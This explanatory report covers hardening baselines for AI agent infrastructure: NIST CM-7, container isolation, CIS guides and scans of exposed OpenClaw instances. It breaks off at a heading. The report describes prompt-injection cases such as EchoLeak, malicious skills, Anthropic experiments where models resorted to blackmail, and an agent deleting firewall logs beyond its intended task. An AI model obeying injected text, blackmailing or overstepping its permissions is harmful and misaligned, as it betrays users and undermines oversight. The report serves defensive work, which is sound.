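# Hardening baselines for AI agent infrastructure: unnecessary services, secure defaults and least functionality

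## What AI agents run on, and what a hardening baseline is

Hardening a computer system means removing or closing whatever an attacker could use. A hardening baseline is an agreed, written set of secure settings for one kind of system, precise enough that an administrator or a script can check any system of that kind against it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public repository of such baselines for products from operating systems to printers. *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026) includes AI systems, and the hardware and software they run on, among the things these baselines can cover.

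An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool is any function the harness offers the model, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command. Whether an agent can use its tools to delete a directory or send a file to a stranger depends heavily on how someone set up the machine it runs on. On 1 May 2026, security agencies from five countries published joint guidance on adopting agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named privilege escalation (a program gaining rights nobody meant it to have) and emergent behaviour among the new risks. The guidance sorts the risks into five areas, and TechInformed reports that design and configuration is one of them.

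### One tool call, from model to network

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a user's request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness first builds a list of messages: its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything it has stored about the user (here, where the user lives) and the request itself. It sends the list to the model, which often runs on another company's servers, and the model returns text. If the text has the form of a tool call, such as a weather lookup with a place and dates, the harness parses it and carries it out, because the model itself cannot open a file or a connection.

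Suppose the lookup runs as a command. The harness starts a process, a running program with its own memory, from one of the programs in the container image, the package of files from which the container starts. The process reaches the weather service through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the process's permissions, creates the connection, and sends and receives data over it. In a tightly controlled deployment, the traffic then passes through a proxy outside the agent's environment, which checks the destination against an outbound allowlist, a list of the only places the system may contact. The reply returns by the same route, and the harness appends it to the message list. The loop then repeats, next for the spreadsheet, and continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

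| Layer | What it holds in the weather example | What does not belong there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Weather lookup, spreadsheet writer | A general command line, a mail sender |
| Container image | The programs and libraries those tools need | Compilers, test utilities, saved passwords |
| Container or virtual machine | The processes, with their own view of files and network | Host folders the task does not use, leftover root powers |
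| Host | Operating system, kernel, the software that starts containers | Kernel features and background services that nothing uses |
| Surrounding services | Proxy, credential store, log collector, the model's interface | Open routes to other internal systems |

Deployments differ in where the harness runs. In the setups described in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for its coding agent Claude Code, the harness runs inside the container or virtual machine along with everything it starts. IronClaw, one of four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, instead runs individual tools in small sandboxes that the harness controls. A baseline has to record which arrangement it is written for, because when the harness and its tools share a container or virtual machine, the tools can reach the harness's settings and logs unless something else protects them.

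Every tool's output in the loop goes into the same message list, where it can influence the next call. Pirch and colleagues compare this design to an operating system without separate memory for each program, and they found no deliberate attempt to fix it in any of the four agents. Machine settings cannot fix it either, since a hardened container only limits what the next call can do.

### System calls and the means of limiting them

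A program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, use the network or start another program. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, every process has a large number of them available and never uses many of them. Each unused call still leads into kernel code, where a bug may put the whole machine at risk. The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that an attacker or a misdirected agent can reach.

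A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. Code inside a container makes system calls directly to that kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the code escape. Anthropic rates the strength of container isolation as dependent on the setup, and that of virtual machines as excellent if they are set up correctly.

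A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel. Processor features and a supervising program, the hypervisor, isolate it from the host, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel does not directly expose the host's. An attacker can still target the hypervisor and the code that simulates disks and network cards, which is why Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically the safer choice. A microVM simulates very few devices. gVisor, a middle option between an ordinary container and a virtual machine, is software that handles most of a container's system calls itself before they reach the host's kernel. According to Anthropic's figures, it adds almost no overhead to pure computation, makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and can slow work that constantly opens and closes files by a factor of 10 to 200. A coding agent opens and closes many files when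 it searches a large repository.

On traditional Unix systems, root processes bypass the kernel's permission checks and all other processes are subject to them. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists CAP_NET_ADMIN for configuring network interfaces and firewall rules, and CAP_SYS_MODULE for loading code into the kernel. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many powers that *capabilities(7)* says it can plausibly be called "the new root", so dropping every other capability from a container restricts it much less than the number dropped suggests.

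A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a process may make. The kernel runs the filter on each call's number and arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Child processes inherit the filter. Docker, whose software builds and runs containers, ships a default filter that blocks around 44 calls and describes it as "moderately protective", a compromise that lets most applications run unchanged. The kernel's developers warn that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". A filter can check only the raw arguments and cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory. File names are passed to the kernel as pointers, so a filter can block a process from opening any files but cannot allow some files and block others.

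Landlock lets a process restrict its own file access, for instance to two named directories, without root. The process cannot lift the restriction afterwards, and its child processes inherit it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) also documents network rules, for TCP ports from version 4 of the interface and for UDP ports from version 10. These rules filter by port number and ignore the destination, so a process allowed to use the standard HTTPS port can use it to contact any website. The proxy is still needed to restrict which websites the process can reach.

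Salaün also advises programs to check which restrictions the running kernel supports, drop the rest, and continue. This is sensible for an application that has to run anywhere, but it makes a baseline unreliable because the same agent software may be well confined on one host and barely confined on another. A baseline that relies on Landlock should state the minimum interface version and check for it.

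### The baseline itself

NIST's glossary defines a *baseline configuration* as a documented set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that they can change only through a change-control procedure. Quinn and Heiserman prefer the word "checklist" and give "hardening guide", "benchmark" and "baseline" as other names for it. An entry in a baseline for agent containers might require the agent's processes to run under an ordinary user account. The entry would also give the setting that achieves this, a command that shows which account is in use, and the reason for the requirement. People need the command to detect drift, which is the gap that opens between a system's actual settings and its baseline as people make hurried changes.

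Such lists are needed largely because of how vendors ship products. Quinn and Heiserman note that vendors may switch off restrictive settings so that a product works for as many customers as possible, which leaves many products vulnerable as installed. A product with secure defaults ships with the safe settings on, and users must deliberately change them to take a risk. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should have secure defaults because ordinary users cannot be expected to know what each setting implies. They ran their four agents on the recommended defaults wherever possible and found that each was vulnerable to at least one severe attack.

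Anthropic is less strict about uniformity. Its guide offers a range of setups because a developer with a laptop does not need the same setup as a company processing many customers' data. Quinn and Heiserman also allow for variation. They treat a checklist as a starting point, to be tested away from live systems and then adapted, with a written reason and an acceptance of the risk for every departure. Copying the strictest checklist available can cause problems. For example, military checklists assume standardised equipment, so a civilian agency that adopts one unchanged may face unintended consequences.

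People easily mistake three other things for a baseline. One is a policy, which states what an organisation wants, for example that agents must not alter the accounts. A baseline specifies the setting that enforces this and the test that verifies it. The two are easy to confuse with agents because a harness can put the policy directly in the model's instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance takes effect only through the model, and that later text can override it. A read-only directory blocks changes regardless of what text the model receives.

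Patch level, the record of which fixes a system has received, is separate from configuration, so a fully patched server can still run a service that nobody needs. A baseline may demand a minimum patch level, but a carefully configured server can still contain a known flaw, and Quinn and Heiserman state that using a checklist does not remove the need to patch. A checklist can help in the period after a flaw becomes known and before its patch exists, when switching off the affected function may be the only remedy.

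Finally, an isolation boundary, such as the edge of a container or virtual machine, separates components that deserve different degrees of trust. The baseline specifies what lies on each side and which openings connect them. If a virtual machine contains the company's cloud password and has unrestricted internet access, the boundary protects the host well but leaves the company exposed. Anthropic's remedy is to keep credentials outside the boundary, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds them.

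### Least functionality, least privilege and isolation

Most of what goes into a baseline follows from two older rules, least privilege and least functionality. NIST's *least privilege* defines the first as limiting users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Least functionality means that a system should offer only the functions its task needs. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, as reproduced in csf.tools' *PR.PS-01*, describes this as configuring systems to provide "only essential capabilities". US federal standards also have a separate control for least functionality, CM-7, which NIST Mapper's *Least Functionality (CM-7)* shows covers ports, protocols, services and software.

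The two rules overlap enough that people confuse them. Suppose an agent summarises documents, and its container image includes a database client left over from testing. The client runs under an ordinary account with no Linux capabilities and no stored password, so a review of privileges finds nothing wrong. The client is still a functionality problem, because its extra code may contain bugs and it gives the agent a ready means of talking to databases, which this agent should never do. The fix is to delete the client. Now suppose the program that extracts text from the documents runs as root. The agent can't work without that program, so the fix is to take away its root privileges.

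Isolation has a different purpose, which is to limit how far damage spreads after something goes wrong. The database client is still unnecessary inside a microVM, and it can still reach a database if the network allows the connection.

The rules also depend on each other. Some agent developers keep the harness small and move most functions into separate tools, much as some operating system designers keep the kernel small. Pirch and colleagues observe that this improves security only if the separated parts have fewer rights and the harness controls how they interact with it. Otherwise the developers have moved the complexity elsewhere without reducing any part's authority.

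### Attackers, misled agents and mistaken ones

Hardening guides have always addressed the outside attacker who finds a listening service or gets malicious software installed. Agents give that attacker more ways to get malicious software installed, since many accept "skills", which are third-party packages of instructions and sometimes programs. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

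In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need to break into the system. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a web page, a file or an email. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot, from mid-2025, allowed an indirect injection in which a crafted email could cause the assistant to send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

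Developers, including Anthropic by its own account, train models to resist injected text. But Chhabra and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to the defence they faced succeeded half the time against eight defences. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as completely untrusted, as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email. They also reran their attacks on IronClaw with Gemini-2.5 and GPT-5.5 instead of the original model. Most still worked, some after rewording, and one failed on GPT-5.5 within the budget they had set. The test was mainly of the software around the model, so it provides little evidence of how well the newest models resist injected text in general. It is decent evidence that swapping the model does not repair a badly configured system.

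The remaining danger is that an agent causes harm without any adversary involved. It can misread a vague request, lose track of an instruction over a long session, or go further than anyone intended in pursuit of its task. Claude Code has a safeguard for one such case. In its default mode, a command that it recognises as deleting the working directory or another critical path needs a person's approval, even where a standing rule would allow it. Anthropic describes this as a permission gate, not a sandbox, and points readers to file system restrictions for controlling what an agent can write. Chhabra and colleagues mention Anthropic experiments in which models with a goal and wide autonomy resorted to blackmail. A hardening baseline would miss this if the agent's job includes sending email, because no kernel setting can distinguish a threatening message from a polite one.

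Ordinary server software can also do harm in all of these ways, through bugs if not misjudgement, but it follows code paths that its programmers fixed in advance, so it is comparatively easy to set a baseline for. An administrator can run a web server for a week, log the system calls it makes (seccomp has a logging mode for this purpose), and forbid the rest. The same log for an agent would cover only the calls that last week's tasks required. Pirch and colleagues note that even a single skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

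It makes sense to assume that an agent with a command line will sooner or later use anything it finds installed. A forgotten program on a web server usually sits unused until an intruder gets in and finds it, but an agent can run such a program from the start with its normal access, whether for a legitimate purpose, a mistaken one or an attacker's.

Deleting programs, however, has a serious limit for agents that write code. An agent that has lost its download program but kept a Python interpreter can write a new downloader in a few lines. Trimming the image still removes vulnerable code and some temptations, but removing the agent's ability to download requires a restriction in the kernel or at the proxy that its own code cannot get around.

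## The least-functionality rule in US federal standards and its extension to AI agents

US federal agencies must follow least functionality under control CM-7 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue usually cited as SP 800-53. A control is a short statement of what an organisation must do, with blanks for the organisation to fill in, followed by a discussion and often by additions called enhancements. NIST also publishes three lists of controls, for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high harm. NIST calls these lists baselines too, but "control baseline" is clearer because they contain controls rather than settings. STIGViewer's *Least Functionality*, a page in a commercial tool for browsing the catalogue, shows CM-7 in all three.

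### What CM-7 requires

Part (a) of CM-7 requires the organisation to configure the system to provide only the capabilities it has defined as essential to its mission. Part (b) requires it to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols, software and services it has listed. NIST specifies neither the essential capabilities nor the list. The machine-readable text that STIGViewer displays has an unfilled variable in place of the essential capabilities.

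A service can violate part (a) without violating part (b). Suppose a print service came with the operating system of an agent's host, and nobody thought about it. It violates part (a) because nobody defined printing as essential, but it violates part (b) only if someone put it on the forbidden list.

In the discussion, NIST observes that running several services from one component is convenient but riskier, and advises limiting each component to one function where feasible. For agents, this would mean putting the tool that reads incoming documents and the tool that sends email in separate containers. Nine enhancements follow, and NIST's moderate control baseline, which many federal systems must meet, includes three of them.

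| Enhancement to CM-7 | What the organisation does | In the moderate control baseline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Periodic review | Looks for unnecessary or insecure functions at a set interval and removes them | Yes |
| 2. Prevent program execution | Blocks programs that break its usage policies or licence terms | Yes |
| 3. Registration compliance | Holds functions, ports, protocols and services to its registration rules | No |
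| 4. Deny by exception | Lets every program run except those on a forbidden list | No |
| 5. Allow by exception | Lets no program run except those on an approved list | Yes |
| 6. Confined environments | Runs certain user-installed software only in a confined machine with limited privileges | No |
| 7. Protected code execution | Runs code that lacks a warranty or source code only in a confined machine, with explicit approval | No |
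| 8. Binary code | Prohibits such code unless there is a compelling need and a senior official approves | No |
| 9. Unauthorised hardware | Allows only listed hardware | No |

Enhancement 5 is the strictest software rule that an ordinary federal system has to meet, but approving a Python interpreter in effect approves everything Python can run. NIST partly anticipates this by suggesting that organisations break software down into finer levels, including scripts, libraries and kernel functions, and verify each approved item with a digital signature or a checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does). This works well for an agent that only runs a fixed set of scripts, but a coding agent writes new scripts all day, so nobody can list their checksums in advance.

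Enhancements 6 and 7 suit a coding agent better. NIST wrote them for people who install software of doubtful origin, but enhancement 6 lets each organisation define which software it covers, so an organisation could include whatever an agent downloads or writes. Enhancement 7 is harder to apply because it requires someone to approve the code. If a person had to approve every script, the agent would stop every few minutes, so the workable reading is that someone approves a class of code once. Both also refer to a confined "physical or virtual machine" environment. A cautious reader would not count an ordinary container, because it shares the host's kernel.

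### How CM-7 depends on CM-6 and CM-2

Once an organisation decides that a host needs no print service, it still has to disable the service. Control CM-6, on configuration settings, requires it to choose settings in the "most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", apply them, document and approve every deviation, and monitor changes. Control CM-2 requires a current, documented baseline configuration, which the organisation reviews on a schedule, in circumstances it has defined in advance, and whenever someone installs or upgrades a component. If a print service later appears on the host, an administrator can check the CM-2 record to see whether anyone approved it.

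That last trigger for a review is hard to apply to agents, because a coding agent may install several packages in an hour and no review board can meet that often. It is more sensible to apply CM-2 to the image and launch settings from which each session starts, and to discard the session's own changes when it ends. Changes to the image or launch settings would still go through review. NIST offers enhancements that make the system automatically alert staff, restore the approved settings or halt in response to unauthorised changes.

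Another CM-2 enhancement requires a separate baseline for development and test systems, partly because these need more flexibility than live systems. A looser test environment is reasonable for ordinary software, but with agents, the test environment may be where the most capable and least understood models run. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) The first practice is to design and implement technical controls, and a later one is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. An organisation that evaluates strong agents should probably make its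 test baseline at least as strict as its live one.

### One requirement, followed down to a scan result

CM-6 leaves the actual settings to product-specific documents. Two sets of these documents dominate in the United States. The Defense Department publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which its own systems must follow. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks, which volunteers from many organisations write by consensus. Each STIG or Benchmark covers one product, often only one major version.

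The STIG for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, a common server operating system, applies the requirement to prohibit unnecessary services in a rule that the package telnet-server must not be installed. Telnet is an old remote-login service that sends passwords unencrypted. The rule carries the reference CCI-000381, the Defense Department's number for part (a) of CM-7, so an auditor can trace the rule to the control and back. To check the rule by hand, an administrator asks the system's package manager whether telnet-server is present. If it is, the department calls this a finding, and the administrator can fix it with one command that removes the package. The equivalent item in the CIS Benchmark lets the administrator keep telnet-server if another package depends on it, as long as the service is stopped and cannot start.

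Organizations with a thousand machines automate these checks. In its discussion of CM-6, NIST recommends the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a family of standard file formats for this purpose. One file holds the rule and its explanation, and another holds the test. In this case, the test passes if telnet-server is not in the machine's database of installed packages. A scanner such as the free program OpenSCAP runs the test and records a pass or a fail. It can also record that it did not check a rule, usually because nobody has written an automated test for it, and a hurried reader can mistake that for a pass. CIS and the Defense Department revise their documents regularly, so a result is hard to interpret without the version number.

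Passing this rule shows very little about least functionality, because the scanner looked for only one package by name. The system would still pass if it had a different remote-login program or a listener that an agent wrote in ten lines of Python. Hundreds of such rules amount to a long list of forbidden items, which is the approach of part (b).

CIS has a test closer to part (a) in its Critical Security Controls, a set of 18 broad controls that apply to any product. Under Safeguard 4.8, organisations uninstall or disable unnecessary services. To assess this, the assessor compares the authorised services in the organisation's software inventory with the services found on its machines. If the authorised services on an agent's host are a log collector and a container engine, and the scan also finds a print service, the print service fails even if nobody anticipated it. The test depends entirely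 on the inventory, so if the inventory is copied from whatever the machines were already running, every machine passes. CIS expects this safeguard only of its second and third implementation groups, which leaves out the small organisations with the fewest security staff.

### What SP 800-190 adds for containers

A scanner that reads the host's package database normally doesn't see the packages inside a container. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190, 2017), by Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, covers this and related gaps. It groups the risks by five components: images, the registries that store them, the orchestrators that start and stop containers, the running containers, and the host's operating system.

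They recommend that the host run an operating system made only for containers, with other services disabled and a read-only file system wherever possible. They also recommend that images start from a minimal base, run as an ordinary user, and never include SSH or other remote administration tools. Administrators should manage containers through the host or orchestrator. Containers should be grouped by purpose and sensitivity, so that one handling payroll does not share a kernel with one that faces the public.

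Their most useful idea for agents is that nobody should repair a running container. To patch or remove a program, the team changes the image, tests it, and replaces the old containers. NIST SP 800-53 says that virtual machines are hard to inventory because they are invisible on the network when not in use. An agent's container may exist for only four minutes, so a weekly scan would almost certainly miss it. Checking the image and launch settings for compliance before the container starts would cover every session.

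SP 800-190 predates AI agents, though, and assumes that a container runs a known application with predictable behaviour. For example, it suggests tools that learn a container's normal behaviour and flag departures from it, but an agent's behaviour changes with its tasks.

### NIST's planned overlay for agents

NIST adapts SP 800-53 to new technologies through overlays. According to NIST, a community creating an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them for its own risks, adds guidance, and can fill in values the controls leave blank. An overlay for agents could therefore propose what "essential" means in CM-7. Most respondents to NIST's public request for information on agent security wanted something like this. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report widespread agreement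 that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting, and list implementation guidance among commenters' requests to government.

The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, says it was renamed COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The page lists five proposed use cases. Two concern agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. ExecutiveGov, a news site, gives an example from the concept paper, an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows.

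NIST's progress has been slow. When it released the concept paper in August 2025, it aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year starting that October. In January 2026 it instead published a working outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and moved the target for the first two drafts to the quarter ending in June. As of its October update, the project page still offers only the concept paper and the outline. The volume on agents, IR 8605D, is planned as the last of five, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. An agency that deploys agents in December 2026 therefore has to apply CM-7 without an official interpretation of it for agents.

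The January outline gives some idea of what IR 8605D may look like, although it deals with predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. NIST assumes that the organisation already meets the moderate control baseline, but says it will revisit that assumption. As examples, it adds discussion to eleven controls and enhancements without changing their wording. It suggests a value for only one blank, how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The same schedule would suit the reviews in CM-7's first enhancement, since a new model may use old tools in new ways.

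The outline includes CM-2 and CM-6 but omits CM-7 from both the worked examples and the longer list of candidates. This is weak evidence about the agent volume, because NIST states that the list is incomplete and predictive systems have few tools to remove. Omitting CM-7 from the agent volume would be a serious gap. The tailored discussion of CM-2 is more encouraging, because NIST wants the baseline configuration to include machine learning libraries, model configuration and data pipelines, which ordinary company baselines may leave out. By the same reasoning, an agent's baseline would include its harness, standing instructions and list of tools.

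Even when they are finished, NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

### The CIS companion guides

CIS moved faster, releasing three guides on 20 April 2026 that apply its 18 Controls to language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data (CIS, 2026). The security companies Astrix Security and Cequence Security co-wrote the guides.

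CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) interprets the existing safeguards for the layer where an agent plans, calls tools and carries out multi-step tasks. CIS's summary of the guide, *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, lists its main requirements, which include a strict allowlist of tools, boundaries on privileges, identity and access checks on every tool call, and a person's approval for high-impact actions. CIS also distinguishes between agents run by an outside provider, by the company itself, and by a program on the user's own machine. This matters for least functionality because a customer can delete an unneeded tool from its own container but may be unable to delete one from a provider's.

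MCP fits the rule well in principle. CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) describes a design in which an organisation grants each capability individually, such as retrieving data or running a command. An administrator can let an agent read the calendar without also letting it send invitations. But CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* points out that MCP concentrates authority at a single boundary. CIS also warns that MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, can introduce unsafe capabilities through silent updates. A list of approved tool names offers no protection when the tool behind a name changes. The remedy, already in NIST's fifth enhancement, is to approve specific versions and verify their checksums, but an organisation can do this only if it runs the server itself.

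CIS describes all three guides as coauthored by experts from the three organisations. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026) calls Astrix the principal author of the model and agent guides. Sander, who is Astrix's field chief technology officer, recommends that readers begin with an inventory of their models, agents, MCP servers and the credentials that connect them. Astrix's business is securing those credentials, but the advice is sound, and inventories were the first two CIS Controls long before these guides. If the vendors' interests influenced the guides, they probably affected the emphasis. CIS's own summaries cover identities, tool calls, memory and logs at length, but contain almost nothing about the kernel, the container or the services on the host.

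The guides also differ from a Benchmark in that they interpret safeguards that apply to any product, while a Benchmark specifies a setting in a particular product and the command that checks it. In July 2026 CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet for tracking progress on the safeguards for models, agents and MCP. It helps teams plan, but they fill it in by hand, so it doesn't provide the automatic pass or fail result that a scanner would.

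### Who decides what is essential

Under CM-7 the organisation decides which capabilities are essential, and in practice the decision falls to whoever is responsible for the system. Tarleton State University's *CM-7*, a typical filled-in version, requires the owner of each information resource, or someone the owner designates, to configure it for "only essential capabilities for business needs". It doesn't specify what those capabilities are, and NIST warns elsewhere in SP 800-53 that simply restating a control does not make a policy or a procedure. The university's wording does little harm for a mail server, because any competent administrator knows which ports the server needs. For NIST's example of the enterprise copilot, the owner could list the capabilities needed to create a calendar entry, but nobody could write such a list for "streamlining workflows".

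There is still a good case for writing a fixed list. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance that CISA and five other agencies issued in May 2026, describes a scenario in which an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If the owners had limited write access to a list of the directories that patching requires, the deletion would have failed however the insider worded the request. A fixed list also gives a scanner a baseline to compare against, and it helps investigators after an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security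 measures, which is much easier to establish if the operator wrote the limits down.

The objection to listing an agent's permitted tools is that organisations use agents for tasks they cannot specify in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that pursuing "underspecified objectives" is one of the things that distinguish agents. If the list is too short, the agent fails and people widen it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction, and never reviews the permissions again. The agencies also warn that static permission checks often miss the context of a decision, and that outdated allowlists can leave agents with more access than anyone intended. A list of tools also doesn't control how an agent combines them, so an agent that needs to both read files and send messages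 can leak a file.

The documents offer several responses. The most direct is to give agents only jobs that someone can specify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether a repetitive process needs to exist before handing it to an agent. The fixed list would then still work, but companies are not following this advice. CIS reports that enterprises already use AI on sensitive data in live operations, often without knowing which controls it needs.

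A more practical approach is to keep the list of tools fixed and check each use. The agencies give the example of a support agent that looks up customers' accounts using permissions it received at start-up. They want the system to verify each sensitive request. CIS similarly recommends a layer that checks every proposed action against deterministic rules before it runs, and Sander states the underlying principle that a model's output is never an authorisation. Such a rule could let the support agent keep the lookup tool but use it only for the customer whose ticket is open. Someone still has to write the rule, and no one knows how to write a good one for a tool like "run a command".

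Requiring human approval for high-impact actions covers some of what the rules miss. Someone still has to decide beforehand which actions count as high-impact, which is a smaller version of the original question.

These replies are compatible, and they suggest a reasonable way to read "essential" for an agent. The system's owner sets an outer limit that includes every tool, program and destination that any of the agent's permitted tasks could need, and a scanner checks the system against it. The harness or the proxy then narrows the limit to what each task needs. Nothing the agent outputs can widen the limit. Similarly, NIST expects in its January outline that the permissions of people and of software acting for them will change over a system's life.

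This reading works well for an agent that answers support tickets or summarises documents. It is much less useful for a general coding agent, because the agent's outer limit has to include an interpreter, which can do nearly anything a program can do. CM-7 can still remove the print service and the forgotten database client from such an agent's environment. Beyond that, the agent's owner has to rely on the confined machine in enhancements 6 and 7 and on limits to what that machine can reach.

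## OpenClaw's default settings and NVIDIA's hardened image

An owner who never writes down which functions are essential leaves that choice to the vendor, who makes it through the default settings. OpenClaw is a good test of how much those settings matter, because two organisations ship the same agent with different ones. The open-source project distributes it as a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The chipmaker NVIDIA distributes NemoClaw, which Pirch and colleagues class as a wrapper because it has no agent of its own and runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment.

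### What OpenClaw allowed as shipped

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the agent as Clawdbot in November 2025, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and settled on OpenClaw a few days later. Its main component is the gateway, a long-running program that receives messages, passes them to the model, carries out tool calls and serves a web control panel. Censys, an internet-scanning company, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* at the end of January that the gateway listened by default only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach.

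The gateway could originally run without a login. The project removed that setting in the first version named OpenClaw, according to the release notes Cruz quotes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. From then on, the gateway required a token or a password.

OpenClaw set few limits inside the gateway. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) describes the arrangement as "an AI gateway with shell access", meaning access to a command line. The project's May 2026 documentation states that the agent's commands run on the host without approval prompts, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A sandbox was available, but the user had to switch it on.

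OpenClaw's default settings are designed for a gateway that serves one trusted person. If only the owner can give the agent orders, asking the owner to approve every command mostly adds work. But the agent also reads web pages and emails written by other people, and OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that these can contain prompt injections even when nobody else can message the agent. They recommend the sandbox for any agent that handles such content, as most personal assistants do.

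A plugin runs in the gateway's own process, so it can do whatever the gateway can. By May the installer scanned plugins for dangerous code and blocked the worst findings, but it was still up to the owner to set up a plugin allowlist. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, 28 of them about the distribution of plugins and skills. One coordinated audit produced 73 of the advisories, so the total reflects how hard people were looking as well as how weak the software was.

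The project also published a strict configuration, which it called a "hardened baseline in 60 seconds". It keeps the gateway on loopback, denies commands and file tools, and leaves the agent little beyond messaging. The owner then restores tools one at a time for agents that need them. This applies least functionality reasonably well, but users had to find the configuration and paste it in.

### What the internet scans found

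Many users did not keep the gateway local. Censys counted 21,639 instances reachable from the internet on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Bitsight, the security company where Cruz works, scanned the internet daily on OpenClaw's usual port and saw more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses and rated 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that 12,812 were open to complete takeover. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

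The figures for late March differ by a factor of eight. longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March, while *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents with OpenClaw as its case study, cites reports of more than 500,000 instances, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable. Different counting methods probably account for part of the gap. Some scanners count the instances online on one day, while others add up all those seen over weeks. Scanners that rely on the name the software broadcasts also find far fewer instances than those that examine the pages a server returns. The lower figure has a clearer method. None of the counts comes with a total number of installations, so they can't be used to calculate what share of users overrode the default.

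Most of the reachable instances that Censys saw still required a token, but Cruz found that the gateway accepted one as weak as a single letter. The SANS Internet Storm Center published one researcher's log of 52 probes that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI software, recorded between 10 March and 13 April.

According to Cruz, the people who ended up exposed wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, which a gateway on loopback prevents. They rented a cloud server and, during setup, configured the gateway to listen on every network interface. The control panel then wouldn't work over an unencrypted link. Its error message listed two safe fixes but also included the setting that disables the check, and many people changed that setting. Others put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic, in front of the gateway, which then treated visitors as local.

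Some users never had the safe default. E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, published a quick-start script that relaxes two of OpenClaw's login checks, makes the gateway accept connections from outside the local machine and, if the user supplies no token, uses one printed in the guide. *ASTELD* also lists Docker misconfiguration among the causes. OpenClaw's developers point out that traffic to a port published from a Docker container does not go through the host firewall's ordinary rules for incoming connections. An owner can therefore block the port in the firewall and still be exposed.

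### What the project has changed since

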